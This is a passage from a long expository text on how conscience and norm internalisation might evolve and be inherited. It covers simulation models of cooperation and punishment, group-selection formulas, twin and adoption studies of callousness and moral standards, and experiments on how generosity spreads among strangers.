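Delton and three colleagues argued in 2011 that people might cooperate with strangers even if nobody could read their character. People can rarely be sure that they won't meet someone again. Cheating a person they will meet again may lose them years of returned favours, a bigger loss than cooperating needlessly once, so it is better to cooperate when unsure. Odouard and colleagues reply that this assumes a population already full of people who return favours, and that returning favours stops working in larger groups, where nobody can withhold help from one cheat without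 withholding it from everyone.

### When groups punish free riders

In the theories of Simon and Frank, the individual gains from having a conscience. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, asked whether internalisation could evolve when it mainly benefits the group. Their simulated groups face tasks that need joint effort, such as defending against predators or fighting neighbours over territory. Individuals can contribute or leave the work to others, and they can punish those who do not contribute, at some loss to themselves. At the start, norms barely influence anyone's choices.

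Norm internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily, and affected behaviour far more, when the group's norm required people to punish free riders. A norm that only required them to contribute had little effect. Most individuals came to care moderately about the norm, but some simulations also produced a few who would sacrifice anything for the group and a few who were unaffected by the norm.

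Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated the analysis on a finer scale, with 500 groups of 16 individuals. In outline, an individual chooses the conduct that gives the highest value of

u = (1 − α)π + α(v_x x + v_y y)

Here π is the material payoff, x is 1 if a person contributes and 0 if not, and y is 1 if the person punishes and 0 if not. v_x and v_y are the values placed on contributing and punishing in the group's moral teaching. The inherited trait α is the weight an individual gives to that teaching, and it starts between 0 and 0.05. If contributing lowers a person's material payoff by 0.2 and v_x is 0.5, she contributes once α exceeds about 0.29.

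Each generation plays 40 rounds. Groups with more contributions are then more likely to reproduce, individuals with higher payoffs within the surviving groups are more likely to have offspring, and half of each group moves elsewhere. Kido and Takezawa ran this for 30,000 generations, 25 times for each of 121 combinations of v_x and v_y. Where the teaching valued punishing highly enough relative to contributing, more than 80 per cent of individuals contributed, between 30 and 50 per cent punished, and α rose to between 0.2 and 0.4. Where it valued contributing at the maximum of 1 and punishing at only 0.5, about 3 per cent contributed. Kido and Takezawa suggest that free riders exploit the contributions of people who internalize such a norm.

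The cooperative populations contained a minority of vigilantes, who had strongly internalised the duty to punish, and a majority who cared only about payoffs. Nearly everyone contributed, but the majority did so because the vigilantes would punish them for free riding. Punishers in the model catch every free rider, but the majority would presumably cheat if they could do so unseen.

### How much groups must differ

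These simulations rely on competition between groups, as Darwin did when he suggested that tribes of loyal men would defeat tribes without them. Biologists long doubted that such competition could outweigh the disadvantage loyal men faced within their own tribe. A short formula tests whether it does.

Some of the variation in a trait lies between groups and the rest lies within them. Let F be the share that lies between groups, B the amount by which a group's average success rises as the trait becomes more common in it, and C the amount by which carriers do worse than other members of their own group. Selection between groups raises the trait in proportion to B × F, and selection within groups lowers it in proportion to C × (1 − F). The trait becomes more common overall if

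B/C > (1 − F)/F

The benefit must be at least 11.5 times the cost when F = 0.08 and at least 199 times the cost when F = 0.005, a ratio few traits could reach.

F can be small even when groups differ noticeably. If 60 per cent of people return wallets in one town and 40 per cent in another of the same size, F is only 0.04, and the benefit must be 24 times the cost. If the shares are 90 and 10 per cent, F is 0.64, and a benefit of little more than half the cost is enough. Conformity makes common traits more common and rare ones rarer, so it can greatly reduce the benefit required without changing the average share of people who return wallets.

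Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared neighbouring countries, using answers to the World Values Survey to measure culture. The science writer Razib Khan, in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, put their median estimates into the formula. As the table shows, his thresholds are close to but somewhat higher than those for 0.08 and 0.005. The values of F in the first two rows are derived from his thresholds.

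| Estimate | F | B/C must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic, neighbouring countries (median) | about 0.003 | 311.5 |
| Cultural, neighbouring countries (median) | about 0.066 | 14.15 |
| Genetic, ancestral groups (Bowles's baseline) | 0.076 | 12.2 |
| Cultural, United States or China and other countries | 0.10 to 0.20 | 9 to 4 |

The economist Samuel Bowles, who defends a role for genetic group selection, reasoned that small ancestral bands differed more genetically than modern nations do. His figure would make genes about as suitable for group selection as culture. Bell and colleagues concede that ancestral populations may have been unusual, but they do not think data from living populations support such a high value between neighbours. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, which cites the figures in the last row, puts cultural values about ten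 times higher than the relevant genetic ones. It also mentions criticism that Bowles's estimate is inflated.

Cultural differences between groups are not necessarily differences in conscience. Researchers have calculated F from survey answers, songs and versions of a folk tale. A study of Hadza foragers in Tanzania came closer to measuring moral conduct. It recorded how much members of different camps contributed in a public goods game, in which each player gains by keeping money but all gain most if everyone contributes.

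The formula also has different implications for norms and for the capacity to internalise them. Neighbouring groups may hold quite different norms, so a norm can spread by cultural group selection, in which groups that hold it grow, win or are imitated. If the capacity to internalise norms is genetic, group selection has less to act on, because neighbouring groups hardly differ in it. The simulations by Kido and Takezawa suggest that even a small genetic difference can have a large effect on a group's success, which raises B. The simulated groups differed little in α but at times greatly in conduct, because a few extra punishers could make a whole group cooperative.

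### A conscience that follows the majority

Punishment cannot reach acts that nobody sees. Odouard and colleagues built their simulations around that gap. On average, half of all acts in them go unobserved, and individuals know how likely they are to be seen. In each round of a public goods game, an individual can pay a cost c to produce a larger benefit b for the group. The group shares out the total, but gives nothing to anyone it has caught failing to contribute. An individual contributes if

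(chance of being seen) × (share of the benefit) ≥ (1 − π)c

In this formula π stands for a propensity to cooperate, not a payoff. Suppose a share is worth 2 and c is 1. An individual with π = 0 only calculates, and he contributes when the chance of being seen is at least one half. At π = 0.5 a chance of one quarter is enough, and at π = 1 he contributes even when there is no chance of being seen.

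Conscience in the model is a rule for changing π. An internaliser's π moves towards 1 as long as most of the group contributes, and towards 0 otherwise. Odouard and colleagues call this norm internalisation and avoid the word conscience, because the model leaves out guilt and shame. Internalisers start as 2 per cent of the population. Half of the others keep a fixed π, and half adjust it towards whatever value has given them the highest payoff. For comparison, the researchers repeated the simulations with the same number of unconditional cooperators in place of the internalisers.

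They used two models to check that the results did not depend on the details of one. The abstract model has 60 groups of 35. Groups sometimes fight, the more successful one usually wins, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. The naturalistic model starts with 10 groups of 20 on a grid, where they forage, crowd each other and found new groups on neighbouring squares. In the main analyses of both models, an individual has about an even chance of dying in a different group from the one it was born in.

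Internalisers never took over, and their average share of the population ranged from almost nothing to about a third, depending on the ratio of b to c. When that ratio was between roughly 3 and 3.5, their presence substantially raised cooperation. In most of these cases, it at least doubled the amount of cooperation beyond what random errors alone would produce. The effect was greatest when internalisers made up about a tenth of the population. Most of the extra cooperation came from non-internalisers. When more people contribute, each share of the benefit is worth more, so anyone caught free riding loses more, and calculating individuals contribute even when they are less likely to be seen.

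Internalisers also made groups more likely to remain at high or low levels of cooperation. In the abstract model, groups in which more than a fifth were internalisers stayed above 50 per cent cooperation 96 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups with fewer. Groups with more internalisers were also slightly less likely to escape low cooperation, because an internaliser surrounded by free riders learns to free-ride. The naturalistic model showed the same pattern.

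Even so, the naturalistic world as a whole escaped low cooperation more easily when it contained internalisers. A randomly chosen moment of below-average cooperation had a 33 per cent chance of belonging to a slump of more than 3,000 rounds without internalisers, and a 3 per cent chance with them. Odouard and colleagues think that internalisers spread by chance during a slump, when their conscience doesn't put them at a disadvantage. In a few groups cooperation happens to rise above half, the internalisers there keep it there, and those groups then outgrow the others. The abstract model, which mixes migrants from everywhere, showed much less of this effect.

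Once groups become highly cooperative, the internalisers' share falls because they contribute even when unseen, while calculating individuals do not. Cooperation eventually weakens, having a conscience again becomes little disadvantage to the individual, and the cycle can restart.

The researchers stress that nothing stops internalisers from going extinct, but the simulations replenish them. One newborn in a hundred gets a learning rule at random, and a third of these become internalisers. The model is therefore better evidence that a small supply of internalisers has large effects than that conscience can persist without it.

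Internalisers who have learned to cooperate pass the tests of acting unobserved and against their own interest. It is less clear how well their norms would last without the source. In the abstract model, π halves in every round without a cooperating majority. If a fully committed cooperator (π = 1) moves to a group of free riders, π therefore falls to 0.125 after three rounds, which is close to an average lifetime in the model. Most people's consciences presumably weaken more slowly.

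### Conformity first, punishment later

Kido and Takezawa also asked where a majority-following conscience might come from. They gave each individual a second inherited trait, the weight placed on doing what most of the group does. When this trait started near zero, it stayed there, because conforming brought no advantage when individuals faced only problems of cooperation. They then started the trait at an average of 0.3, assuming that conformity had already evolved because it helped people learn useful things, such as where to find food. Biologists call this kind of reuse exaptation, as when feathers that first kept animals warm later helped them fly. The assumption is plausible because researchers have found conformity in two-year-olds, other primates and birds.

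When conformity was already in place, cooperation evolved under many more moral teachings. Even when the group did not teach its members to value contributing or punishing, about 60 per cent contributed. Under the teaching that had produced 3 per cent cooperation before, more than 70 per cent contributed.

The simulations ended in one of two kinds of society. In one, conformity remained strong and about a tenth of individuals punished. In the other, conformity had become weak, nearly half punished, and cooperation was higher and more stable. Many populations moved from the first kind to the second over time. In a typical run, a conformist society cooperated early on, but cooperation fell to about 50 per cent between the 1,000th and 2,000th generations. By around the 2,500th, the society had many punishers and hardly any conformists. Conformity had apparently helped bring about this shift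 by making groups different enough for selection between them to favour people who internalised the duty to punish.

In both Kido and Takezawa's model and that of Odouard and colleagues, the majority-following kind of conscience declines once cooperation is secure. When Kido and Takezawa had children start with their parents' behavior instead of random behavior, conformity preserved free riding so well that cooperation could not emerge. Kido and Takezawa say their model's migration rate, half of each group every generation, is higher than anthropologists observe among hunter-gatherers, whereas Odouard and colleagues cite hunter-gatherer data to support a similar rate.

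### Punishment can hold any norm in place

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise cooperation in large groups, and that the same argument works for any other conduct. Suppose that following a norm costs c, that m people punish anyone who breaks it, and that each of them inflicts a loss of k. Following the norm is cheaper than breaking it if

m × k > c

If c is 2 and k is 0.5, five punishers are enough. The condition does not include the norm's benefit to the group, so five punishers could also enforce a norm that harms everybody. European gentlemen who refused a duel risked losing their friends, and men who thought duelling absurd still fought.

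Punishing rule-breakers puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so people gain by leaving it to others. Boyd and Richerson's solution was a strategy of punishing both rule-breakers and anyone who fails to punish them. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) described another solution in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. Cooperators are at a disadvantage every time they cooperate, but punishers are at a further disadvantage only when there is somebody to punish. Once nearly everyone complies, punishers do hardly worse than the rest, and even weak competition between groups can preserve them.

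Punishment can sustain a norm that nobody has internalised, although people could come to internalise it. Children in such a society see almost everyone comply, so those who learn by following the majority would internalise the norm. Punishment would thus produce the widespread compliance that children learn from, and their conscience would then lead them to comply even when nobody is watching.

### Power as a rival explanation

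If punishment can stabilise any norm, something else must determine which norms become established. Defenders of cultural group selection say that groups with beneficial norms outcompete other groups. The anthropologists Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki argued in 2017 that people promote rules that serve their own interests, and that a society's rules reflect who has the power to promote them. On this view, a landlord might teach tenants that withholding rent is a sin because he benefits when they pay.

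Some models of internalisation support the same conclusion. *Authority matters* accepts that norms may serve either a whole society or "its powerful segments". Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, predicts that a group's average conduct and attitudes depend largely on the balance between material payoffs and the values that an outside authority promotes. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, model individuals who first produce something together and then fight in pairs over the shares. Societies whose members began as equals became both cooperative and hierarchical, so people can internalise a duty to contribute even though the strong take most of what they produce.

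The reply is that power acts within a society, while group selection acts between societies. A ruling class may choose its society's norms, but if those norms ruin the harvest or the army, neighbours will conquer the society, or its people will leave or adopt the neighbours' norms. Rulers also depend on what their subjects produce, so they have a reason to promote honesty and effort.

This reply works for norms that weaken a whole group, but not for norms that merely move wealth from tenants to landlords, since an unfair group can still be strong. Group selection through conquest is also slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995, from records of warfare in New Guinea, that it would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single beneficial norm, whereas a ruling family can change what priests and schools teach within a generation. Power is therefore a serious rival explanation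 of which norms people internalise, though not of whether they ought to obey them. It does less to explain why people can internalise norms at all, because teaching people to internalise a norm only works if they already have that capacity.

### Conditions for persistence

The models assume different costs and benefits, so their conditions are not steps in a single theory. Several could hold in the same society.

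| Explanation | Conscience or its norms persist if | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Docility (Simon, Gintis) | The gain from being teachable exceeds the cost of the altruistic norms learned | Learners must be unable to drop plainly costly norms |
| Commitment (Frank) | Others can detect a conscience cheaply and cheats cannot easily fake one | Cheats return when people stop checking |
| Internalisation with punishment (Gavrilets and Richerson; Kido and Takezawa) | The group's norm values punishing free riders highly enough relative to contributing | Many comply only from fear |
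| Group selection (Bell and colleagues) | B/C exceeds (1 − F)/F | The threshold is roughly 4 to 14 for culture but over 300 on the median genetic estimate |
| Majority-following conscience (Odouard and colleagues) | Groups compete and withhold benefits from free riders they catch; the effect is greatest when benefits are about 3 to 3.5 times costs | Carriers remain a minority and decline when cooperation is high |
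| Conformity that evolved for other purposes (Kido and Takezawa) | Conformity is common before problems of cooperation arise, and children do not simply start with their parents' conduct | Punishment often replaces it |
| Punishment of any norm (Boyd and Richerson) | Punishers together inflict more than compliance costs, and punishing remains cheap or compulsory | It preserves harmful norms equally well |

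## Evidence from twins, adoptees and the children of migrants

Gintis, like Kido and Takezawa, assumed that children genetically inherit the capacity to internalise norms, while Bisin and Verdier assumed that parents can instil their values if they try. Researchers cannot tell who is right by studying ordinary families, because parents usually supply both the genes and the home. Researchers have therefore studied twins, adopted children and the descendants of migrants, whose genes and surroundings are combined in less usual ways.

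### The twin method

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together in one home. *Interpreting estimates of heritability* (Stenberg, 2013) describes the classical twin method, which compares how closely identical twins resemble each other with how closely fraternal twins do.

Suppose that researchers score twins on proneness to guilt. The scores correlate at 0.60 between identical twins and at 0.35 between fraternal twins, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more resemblance than between strangers. Let h² again be the heritability, c² the share of the differences between people that goes with the shared environment, which means everything besides genes that makes twins in one family alike, and e² the rest. Identical twins have all of h² and c² in common, and fraternal twins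 have half of h² and all of c²:

h² + c² = 0.60

h²/2 + c² = 0.35

Subtracting the second line from the first gives h²/2 = 0.25, so heritability is 0.50. The shared environment accounts for 0.10, and the remaining 0.40 reflects experiences that only one twin had and measurement error.

The calculation relies on the equal-environments assumption, that the surroundings that affect the trait are no more alike for identical twins than for fraternal ones. Critics object that parents often dress identical twins alike, and that these twins spend more time together and share more friends. If such treatment makes them more alike in guilt, the equations attribute the extra resemblance to genes and double it. If 0.05 of the 0.60 came from more similar treatment, the true heritability would be 0.40 and the shared environment 0.15. In 2014 the criminologists Callie Burt and Ronald Simons called on their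 discipline to give up heritability studies.

Defenders reply that similar treatment matters only if it affects the trait in question. In a large study of American school pupils published in 1976, John Loehlin and Robert Nichols found that identical twins whose parents had treated them more alike were hardly more alike in personality. Other researchers have studied twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical, and found that resemblance mostly follows the twins' actual genes. These findings make a large error unlikely for personality in general, but the error may be larger for conscience, since friends teach each other norms and identical twins share more friends than fraternal twins do. The method can also understate heritability if conscientious people tend to marry each other, because fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genes.

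Parents can have a large influence even when the estimate for the shared environment is small. A strict father may make one twin scrupulous and the other rebellious, and that effect falls under e². The equations also cannot detect the effect of a norm that every family in the country teaches, because it creates no differences between people.

### Callousness and kindness in children

Psychologists call a lack of guilt combined with little concern for other people's feelings "callous-unemotional traits", which are close to a weak conscience. *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (Viding and colleagues, 2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins at the end of their first school year. It selected children who scored at least 1.3 standard deviations above average on these traits and measured how close their twins came to that extreme. *Psychopathic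 personality traits in 5 year old twins* reports the study's heritability estimate as 67 per cent.

Viding and colleagues divided badly behaved children by whether they were callous. In the callous group, heritability of the bad behaviour was 81 per cent and the shared environment had no detectable influence. In the others, genes and the shared environment each had a moderate influence. Children may therefore break the same rules for different reasons, and the genetic influence is stronger in those who seem not to feel guilty.

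Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed twins from the same British project to age 16, using mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs. The table shows the correlations and the estimates from their full statistical model, which are close to those from the simple equations.

| Age | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment | Rest |
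|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The shared-environment effect that appears from age nine might reflect the home or school. It might also come partly from the mothers' ratings, since a mother who rates both her children leniently makes them look more alike than they are.

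A child's level of callousness can change despite these genetic influences. Scores at 7 and 16 correlated at only 0.31. Genetic influences already present at 7 explained 14 per cent of the differences at 16, while genetic influences not detected at earlier ages explained 36 per cent. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that different genes may become important as adolescents get better at planning and more sensitive to what others think.

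Only one of the seven items on the mothers' questionnaire was about guilt. Others covered whether the child was considerate, helped people who were hurt and had at least one good friend. The estimates therefore mix conscience with prosocial disposition and popularity.

For kindness by itself, the influence of genes and shared environment changes markedly with age. Knafo and Plomin (2006), in *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, analysed parents' ratings of 9,424 twin pairs from the same project. Between the ages of two and seven, the genetic share of the variation rose from 0.32 to 0.61 and the shared-environment share fell from 0.47 to 0.03. Teachers' ratings at seven largely agreed. Perhaps toddlers behave as their household does, and differ more by temperament once they spend their days elsewhere. Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, in *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition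 Toward Empathy*, instead observed how 409 twin pairs reacted when their mother or an examiner pretended to be in pain, and found a similar shift towards genetic influence between 14 and 36 months.

All of these studies record behaviour in front of an adult, so none of them applies the test of acting unobserved.

### Honesty and fairness in adults

Loewen, Dawes and colleagues (2013), in *The heritability of moral standards for everyday dishonesty*, asked over 2,000 Swedish adult twins how acceptable they found four dishonest acts, and attributed much of the variation to genetic differences. Evo and Proud's *Compliance with moral norms* (2014), a personal blog post about the paper, gives the estimates as about 42 per cent for claiming sick pay while healthy and for dodging fares, 40 per cent for taking bribes and 26 per cent for evading tax. Only 1.4 per cent of the twins accepted false sick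 pay claims, and even tax evasion had the support of fewer than one in ten, so nearly all the twins shared the same norms and differed mostly in how firmly they held them. However, it is easy to condemn dishonesty in a survey, and people who condemn fare-dodging may still do it.

Games for real money come closer to testing whether people behave well at a cost to themselves. Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007), in *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*, had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game, the game of offers and refusals that Falkenstein and colleagues used in their microbiome trial. Identical twins were similar in the lowest offers they would accept, but fraternal twins were not. According to Janssen (2007), in *Genetics and Ultimatum Game*, genetic differences accounted for at least 40 per cent of the variation in these minimums. But Reuter, Felten and colleagues (2013),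 in *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making*, note that the study detected no genetic influence on how much people offered. People may also refuse a low offer out of pride or anger as easily as out of a sense of justice.

In the trust game, one player can send money to a stranger, the researchers multiply it, and the stranger decides how much to return. Returning money means giving it up for someone you will never meet, which is similar to handing in a lost wallet. Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2008), in *Heritability of cooperative behavior in the trust game*, ran the game with twins in Sweden and the United States and estimated the heritability of returning money at a little under 20 per cent in both countries. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, also estimated fairly low heritability for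 contributions to a common pot, but the estimates were higher when the twins knew that others had given generously.

Conscience could be less heritable than the questionnaires suggest, but the lower estimates from games may also reflect how it is measured. A mother's rating sums up years of behaviour, while a single decision in a game depends partly on mood and on how well the player understood the rules. Mood and understanding can differ even between identical twins, and these differences are included in e², so heritability estimates from games tend to be low whatever the true influence of genes.

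One small study addresses the capacity to absorb norms, the trait that the youngest child in the wallet example shares with his mother. In *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed 93 pairs of young Chinese twins 48 offers, which gave them between 4 and 50 per cent of the money. They used each twin's refusals to estimate how quickly his or her idea of an acceptable offer shifted towards recent offers. The heritability of this speed was 0.36, with a wide margin of error. A twin who stops refusing low offers may have learned to expect less without coming to think the offers fair.

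Moral outlook is also partly heritable. *Testing heritability of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2022) combined two twin studies with 2,020 participants and found strong heritability for five broad moral concerns, including loyalty and fairness. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports that the belief that one should promote everybody's welfare impartially was 58 per cent heritable in a sample of Australian twins. These findings suggest that genes affect more than how strongly people feel bound by norms. But someone disposed to value loyalty still has to learn what to be loyal to, such as a clan, a trade union or a king.

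### The search for particular genes

Twin studies estimate how much genes matter without identifying specific ones. Genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands of points in people's DNA for variants that are more common among those with a given trait. Most of these studies on traits related to conscience have looked at antisocial behaviour.

Tielbeek, Medland and colleagues (2012), in *Unraveling the Genetic Etiology of Adult Antisocial Behavior*, tested 4,816 people and found no genetic variant that met the required standard of evidence. *Exploring the Genomic Architectures of Health, Physical Traits and Antisocial Behavioral Outcomes* reports a later pooled analysis of 31,968 people that found a few promising candidates, none of them reliable. In 2022 an international consortium with more than 85,000 participants reported the first firm association, in FOXP2, a gene previously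 linked to speech. *Genome-wide association study of antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria* reports one variant that barely reached significance among 3,217 people with alcohol dependence.

Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, predict little about antisocial behaviour. *Using polygenic scores to assess liability to antisocial behavior* compared 227 people who had committed homicide in Russia with 254 healthy volunteers. A score built from ten variants explained between 1.1 and 1.5 per cent of the variation in liability. This is within the range of 0.1 to 3 per cent that *A common neural signature between genetic and environmental risk for mental illness* gives as usual for behaviour.

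Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genes, much more than genetic studies have traced to specific variants. Part of the gap probably comes from thousands of variants whose effects are too small to measure in samples of this size, and part from rare variants that the genetic studies do not test. Twin studies may also overstate heritability. Larger samples should narrow the gap. Antisocial behaviour will still be a poor measure of a weak conscience, because people also break the law out of impulsiveness, drunkenness or need.

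### Children whom other families raised

Adoption separates the parents who supply the genes from those who supply the home. In 1984 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick and two colleagues published a study of court records for more than 14,000 Danish adoptees. Among sons with no convicted biological or adoptive parent, 13.5 per cent had a criminal conviction. The figure was 14.7 per cent if only an adoptive parent had a conviction, 20 per cent if only a biological parent did, and 24.5 per cent if both did. The link with biological parents held for property crime such as theft, but not for violence. Mednick and his colleagues used real offences, which matters for a trait like honesty, but court records miss offenders who were never caught.

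In *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors*, Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied callousness itself and measured how adoptive parents behaved. They followed 561 adopted American children, half of whom were placed with their adoptive families within two days of birth. When a child was three to six months old, the biological mother answered questions about her own antisocial behaviour, and the researchers used the ten most serious acts as their measure. At 18 months, they filmed the adoptive mother and child tidying up together for three minutes and counted how often she praised or thanked the child. At 27 months, the adoptive mother reported on the child's callous-unemotional behaviour, such as showing no guilt after misbehaving.

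Children whose biological mothers had committed more serious acts were more callous, although those mothers had not raised them. Each standard deviation increase in the severity of the mother's acts predicted a child about 0.16 standard deviations more callous, on average. The biological mother's history did not predict defiance or inattention. Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more were less callous, with an effect of −0.19. This result held when Hyde and colleagues controlled for how callous the children had been at 18 months, so it is unlikely that mothers were just praising the easier children.

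The two influences also interacted. The link between the biological mother's behaviour and the child's callousness was 0.24 where the adoptive mother gave little praise, but only 0.01 where she gave a lot. If every parent in a population praised their children warmly, this inherited risk might have little effect, and callousness would be less heritable.

Adoption does not separate the effects of genes from those of pregnancy, since the biological mother provides both. Hyde and colleagues adjusted for complications before and during birth, but such adjustments are never complete. The adoptive mother also rated the child's behaviour, and a mother who praises often may rate her child more favourably. The researchers coded praise for only 334 of the families, and the adoptive families were generally well off. The effects are also modest, each accounting separately for about 3 or 4 per cent of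 the differences between children. Even so, the study is better evidence for the influence of upbringing than any comparison of parents with their own biological children.

A companion paper, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), suggests that these children inherit a fearless temperament. Toddlers whose biological mothers were fearless were more fearless themselves, and they later became more callous. Positive parenting by the adoptive mother also weakened this link.

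### Watching conscience form

Fearfulness also matters in Grazyna Kochanska's research on the years when children first follow rules without supervision. Linquist used her finding about anxious toddlers in his account of guilt. In a typical session, a mother tells her toddler not to touch some attractive toys on a low shelf, then leaves the room while a camera records.

Kochanska distinguished two kinds of obedience. In committed compliance, a child takes up the mother's request eagerly, as if it were the child's own idea. In situational compliance, the child does what the mother asks but stops as soon as she stops prompting. In a 1995 study with Nazan Aksan, children who had shown more committed compliance were more likely to leave the forbidden toys alone when nobody else was in the room.

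Kochanska and her colleagues studied guilt by staging accidents. They handed each child an object that was rigged to fall apart and that its owner supposedly treasured. They recorded signs of discomfort, such as squirming and looking away, and then assured the children that it was not their fault. In their results for about a hundred children, published in 2002, fearful children showed more guilt, and children whose mothers relied on force and threats showed less. Children who showed more guilt as toddlers tended to break fewer rules at four and a half.

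A study published in 2010 followed another hundred or so families for longer. It recorded whether children followed their mother's and father's rules when out of the parents' sight at ages two, three and four. Children who followed the rules more consistently got on better and behaved better at six and a half. They also tended to describe themselves as more moral, which partly explained the link.

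Different children seem to need different treatment. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers, while a warm and secure relationship with their mother predicted one in fearless toddlers. This fits the adoption findings, in which praise most helped the children with the greatest inherited risk.

Kochanska's experiments test how children act when unobserved more directly than any twin study. However, the child gives up little by behaving well, and the mother is only in the next room. The experiments also studied parents with their biological children, so a gentle mother with a strong conscience may have passed on her proneness to guilt genetically.

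Comparing identical twins rules out inherited genes as the cause of differences between them. Takahashi and colleagues describe two studies of twins whose parents treated one more harshly than the other. One study measured harsh treatment and callousness at the same time and found that the twin treated more harshly was more callous. The other followed children over time and found no such effect after accounting for how callous they already were. Parents may have been reacting to callousness that was already there.

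### What the descendants of migrants keep

Studying cultural inheritance requires a different comparison, because twins and their neighbours usually grow up with the same national norms. Economists have mostly studied trust, since many surveys ask whether most people can be trusted. Thomas Dohmen and three colleagues showed in 2012 that German parents and children tend to give similar answers. The children's answers also resembled those of other people in their region, which suggests that transmission is oblique or horizontal as well as vertical.

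Parents and children might agree because they share genes, but twin studies of trust have produced conflicting results. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found almost no genetic influence in a sample of 1,012 people. Wootton, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, estimated heritability at 57 per cent in more than 7,000 adolescents. Age, question wording and country could all contribute to the difference.

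In *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), the economists Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc compared Americans whose ancestors had come from different countries. Although all of them lived under American laws, those with roots in high-trust countries such as Sweden were more trusting than those with roots in low-trust countries, sometimes generations after their families had arrived. Algan and Cahuc also compared descendants of earlier and later arrivals from the same country to estimate how trust in that country had changed over the twentieth century. Natural selection is unlikely to have caused changes over so few generations.

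Children can apparently learn an outlook at home that the rest of the town does not share, as Bisin and Verdier's main model requires. But many migrant families live among others from the same country, who may also teach it to the children. Emigrants may also have differed from the people who stayed behind.

Inherited trust comes close to passing the third test because it persists for generations in a new country, without its original source. But trust is mainly a belief about other people's honesty, and it may not reflect a person's own. For example, a scrupulous person who has been robbed twice may trust nobody. Respondents also sacrifice nothing by answering a survey.

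The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied conduct instead, in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007). Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines because they had immunity. Over five years they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid. Diplomats from Kuwait averaged nearly 250 violations each a year, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to break the rules more often, even after accounting for national income.

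Diplomats who parked legally in Manhattan spent time and money to do so, even though they had no fear of a fine. However, the city recorded every ticket, and their superiors could have found out. The diplomats also worked beside compatriots, who may have kept the old norm going. They were not a random sample of their nations, since a corrupt government may appoint people who are used to privilege. Diplomats from countries with a less favourable view of the United States committed more violations, so some of the illegal parking may have expressed dislike of the host country.

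In late 2002 the city gained the power to confiscate offenders' diplomatic number plates, and violations fell by about 98 per cent. After that, researchers could no longer tell from the parking records whether a diplomat who parked legally was following an internalised norm or protecting his plates.

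## Experiments on whether good conduct spreads between people

Experimenters can test directly whether one person's good conduct makes another behave better, and whether the improvement lasts after the two separate, because they control who meets whom and what each person sees. Fisman and Miguel did not have this control in their study of diplomats. They could not choose which diplomats worked together or stop the city from recording where they parked.

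### Giving among reshuffled strangers

Fowler and Christakis (2010), in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks*, looked for the spread of cooperation in public goods games that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had run with 240 people. Players in groups of four each had 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so giving one cost the giver 0.6 tokens and earned the other three a total of 1.2. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone gave everything, compared with 20 if no one gave anything.

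After each round, players saw what the others in their group had given, then moved to a new group. They played six rounds anonymously and never met anyone twice, so a generous player could not expect a favour in return or build a reputation.

For each extra token that someone in their group gave, players gave about 0.19 tokens more to a group of strangers in the next round. The effect also reached people who had never met the first giver. If Ann played with Ben in round one and Ben played with Carla in round two, Carla gave about 0.07 tokens more in round three for each extra token Ann had given. In another version of the game, where players could pay to reduce the income of others in their group, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05, and the next person along the chain gave about 0.06 more.

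Fowler and Christakis estimate that one extra token given in the first round led other players to give about three more over the whole game. In the version without punishment, 1.8 of these came from the three people who had seen the gift and 1.2 from nine people whom those three met later. The total is rough because it includes only statistically significant effects. The effect on Carla should be about Ann's effect on Ben multiplied by Ben's effect on Carla, and 0.19 × 0.19 is about 0.04. An influence that shrinks this much at every step soon becomes too small to measure. The calculated 0.04 is lower than the estimate of 0.07 for Carla but within its margin of error.

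Stinginess spread in the same way. A player who gave less led others to give less, and without punishment average contributions fell as the game went on.

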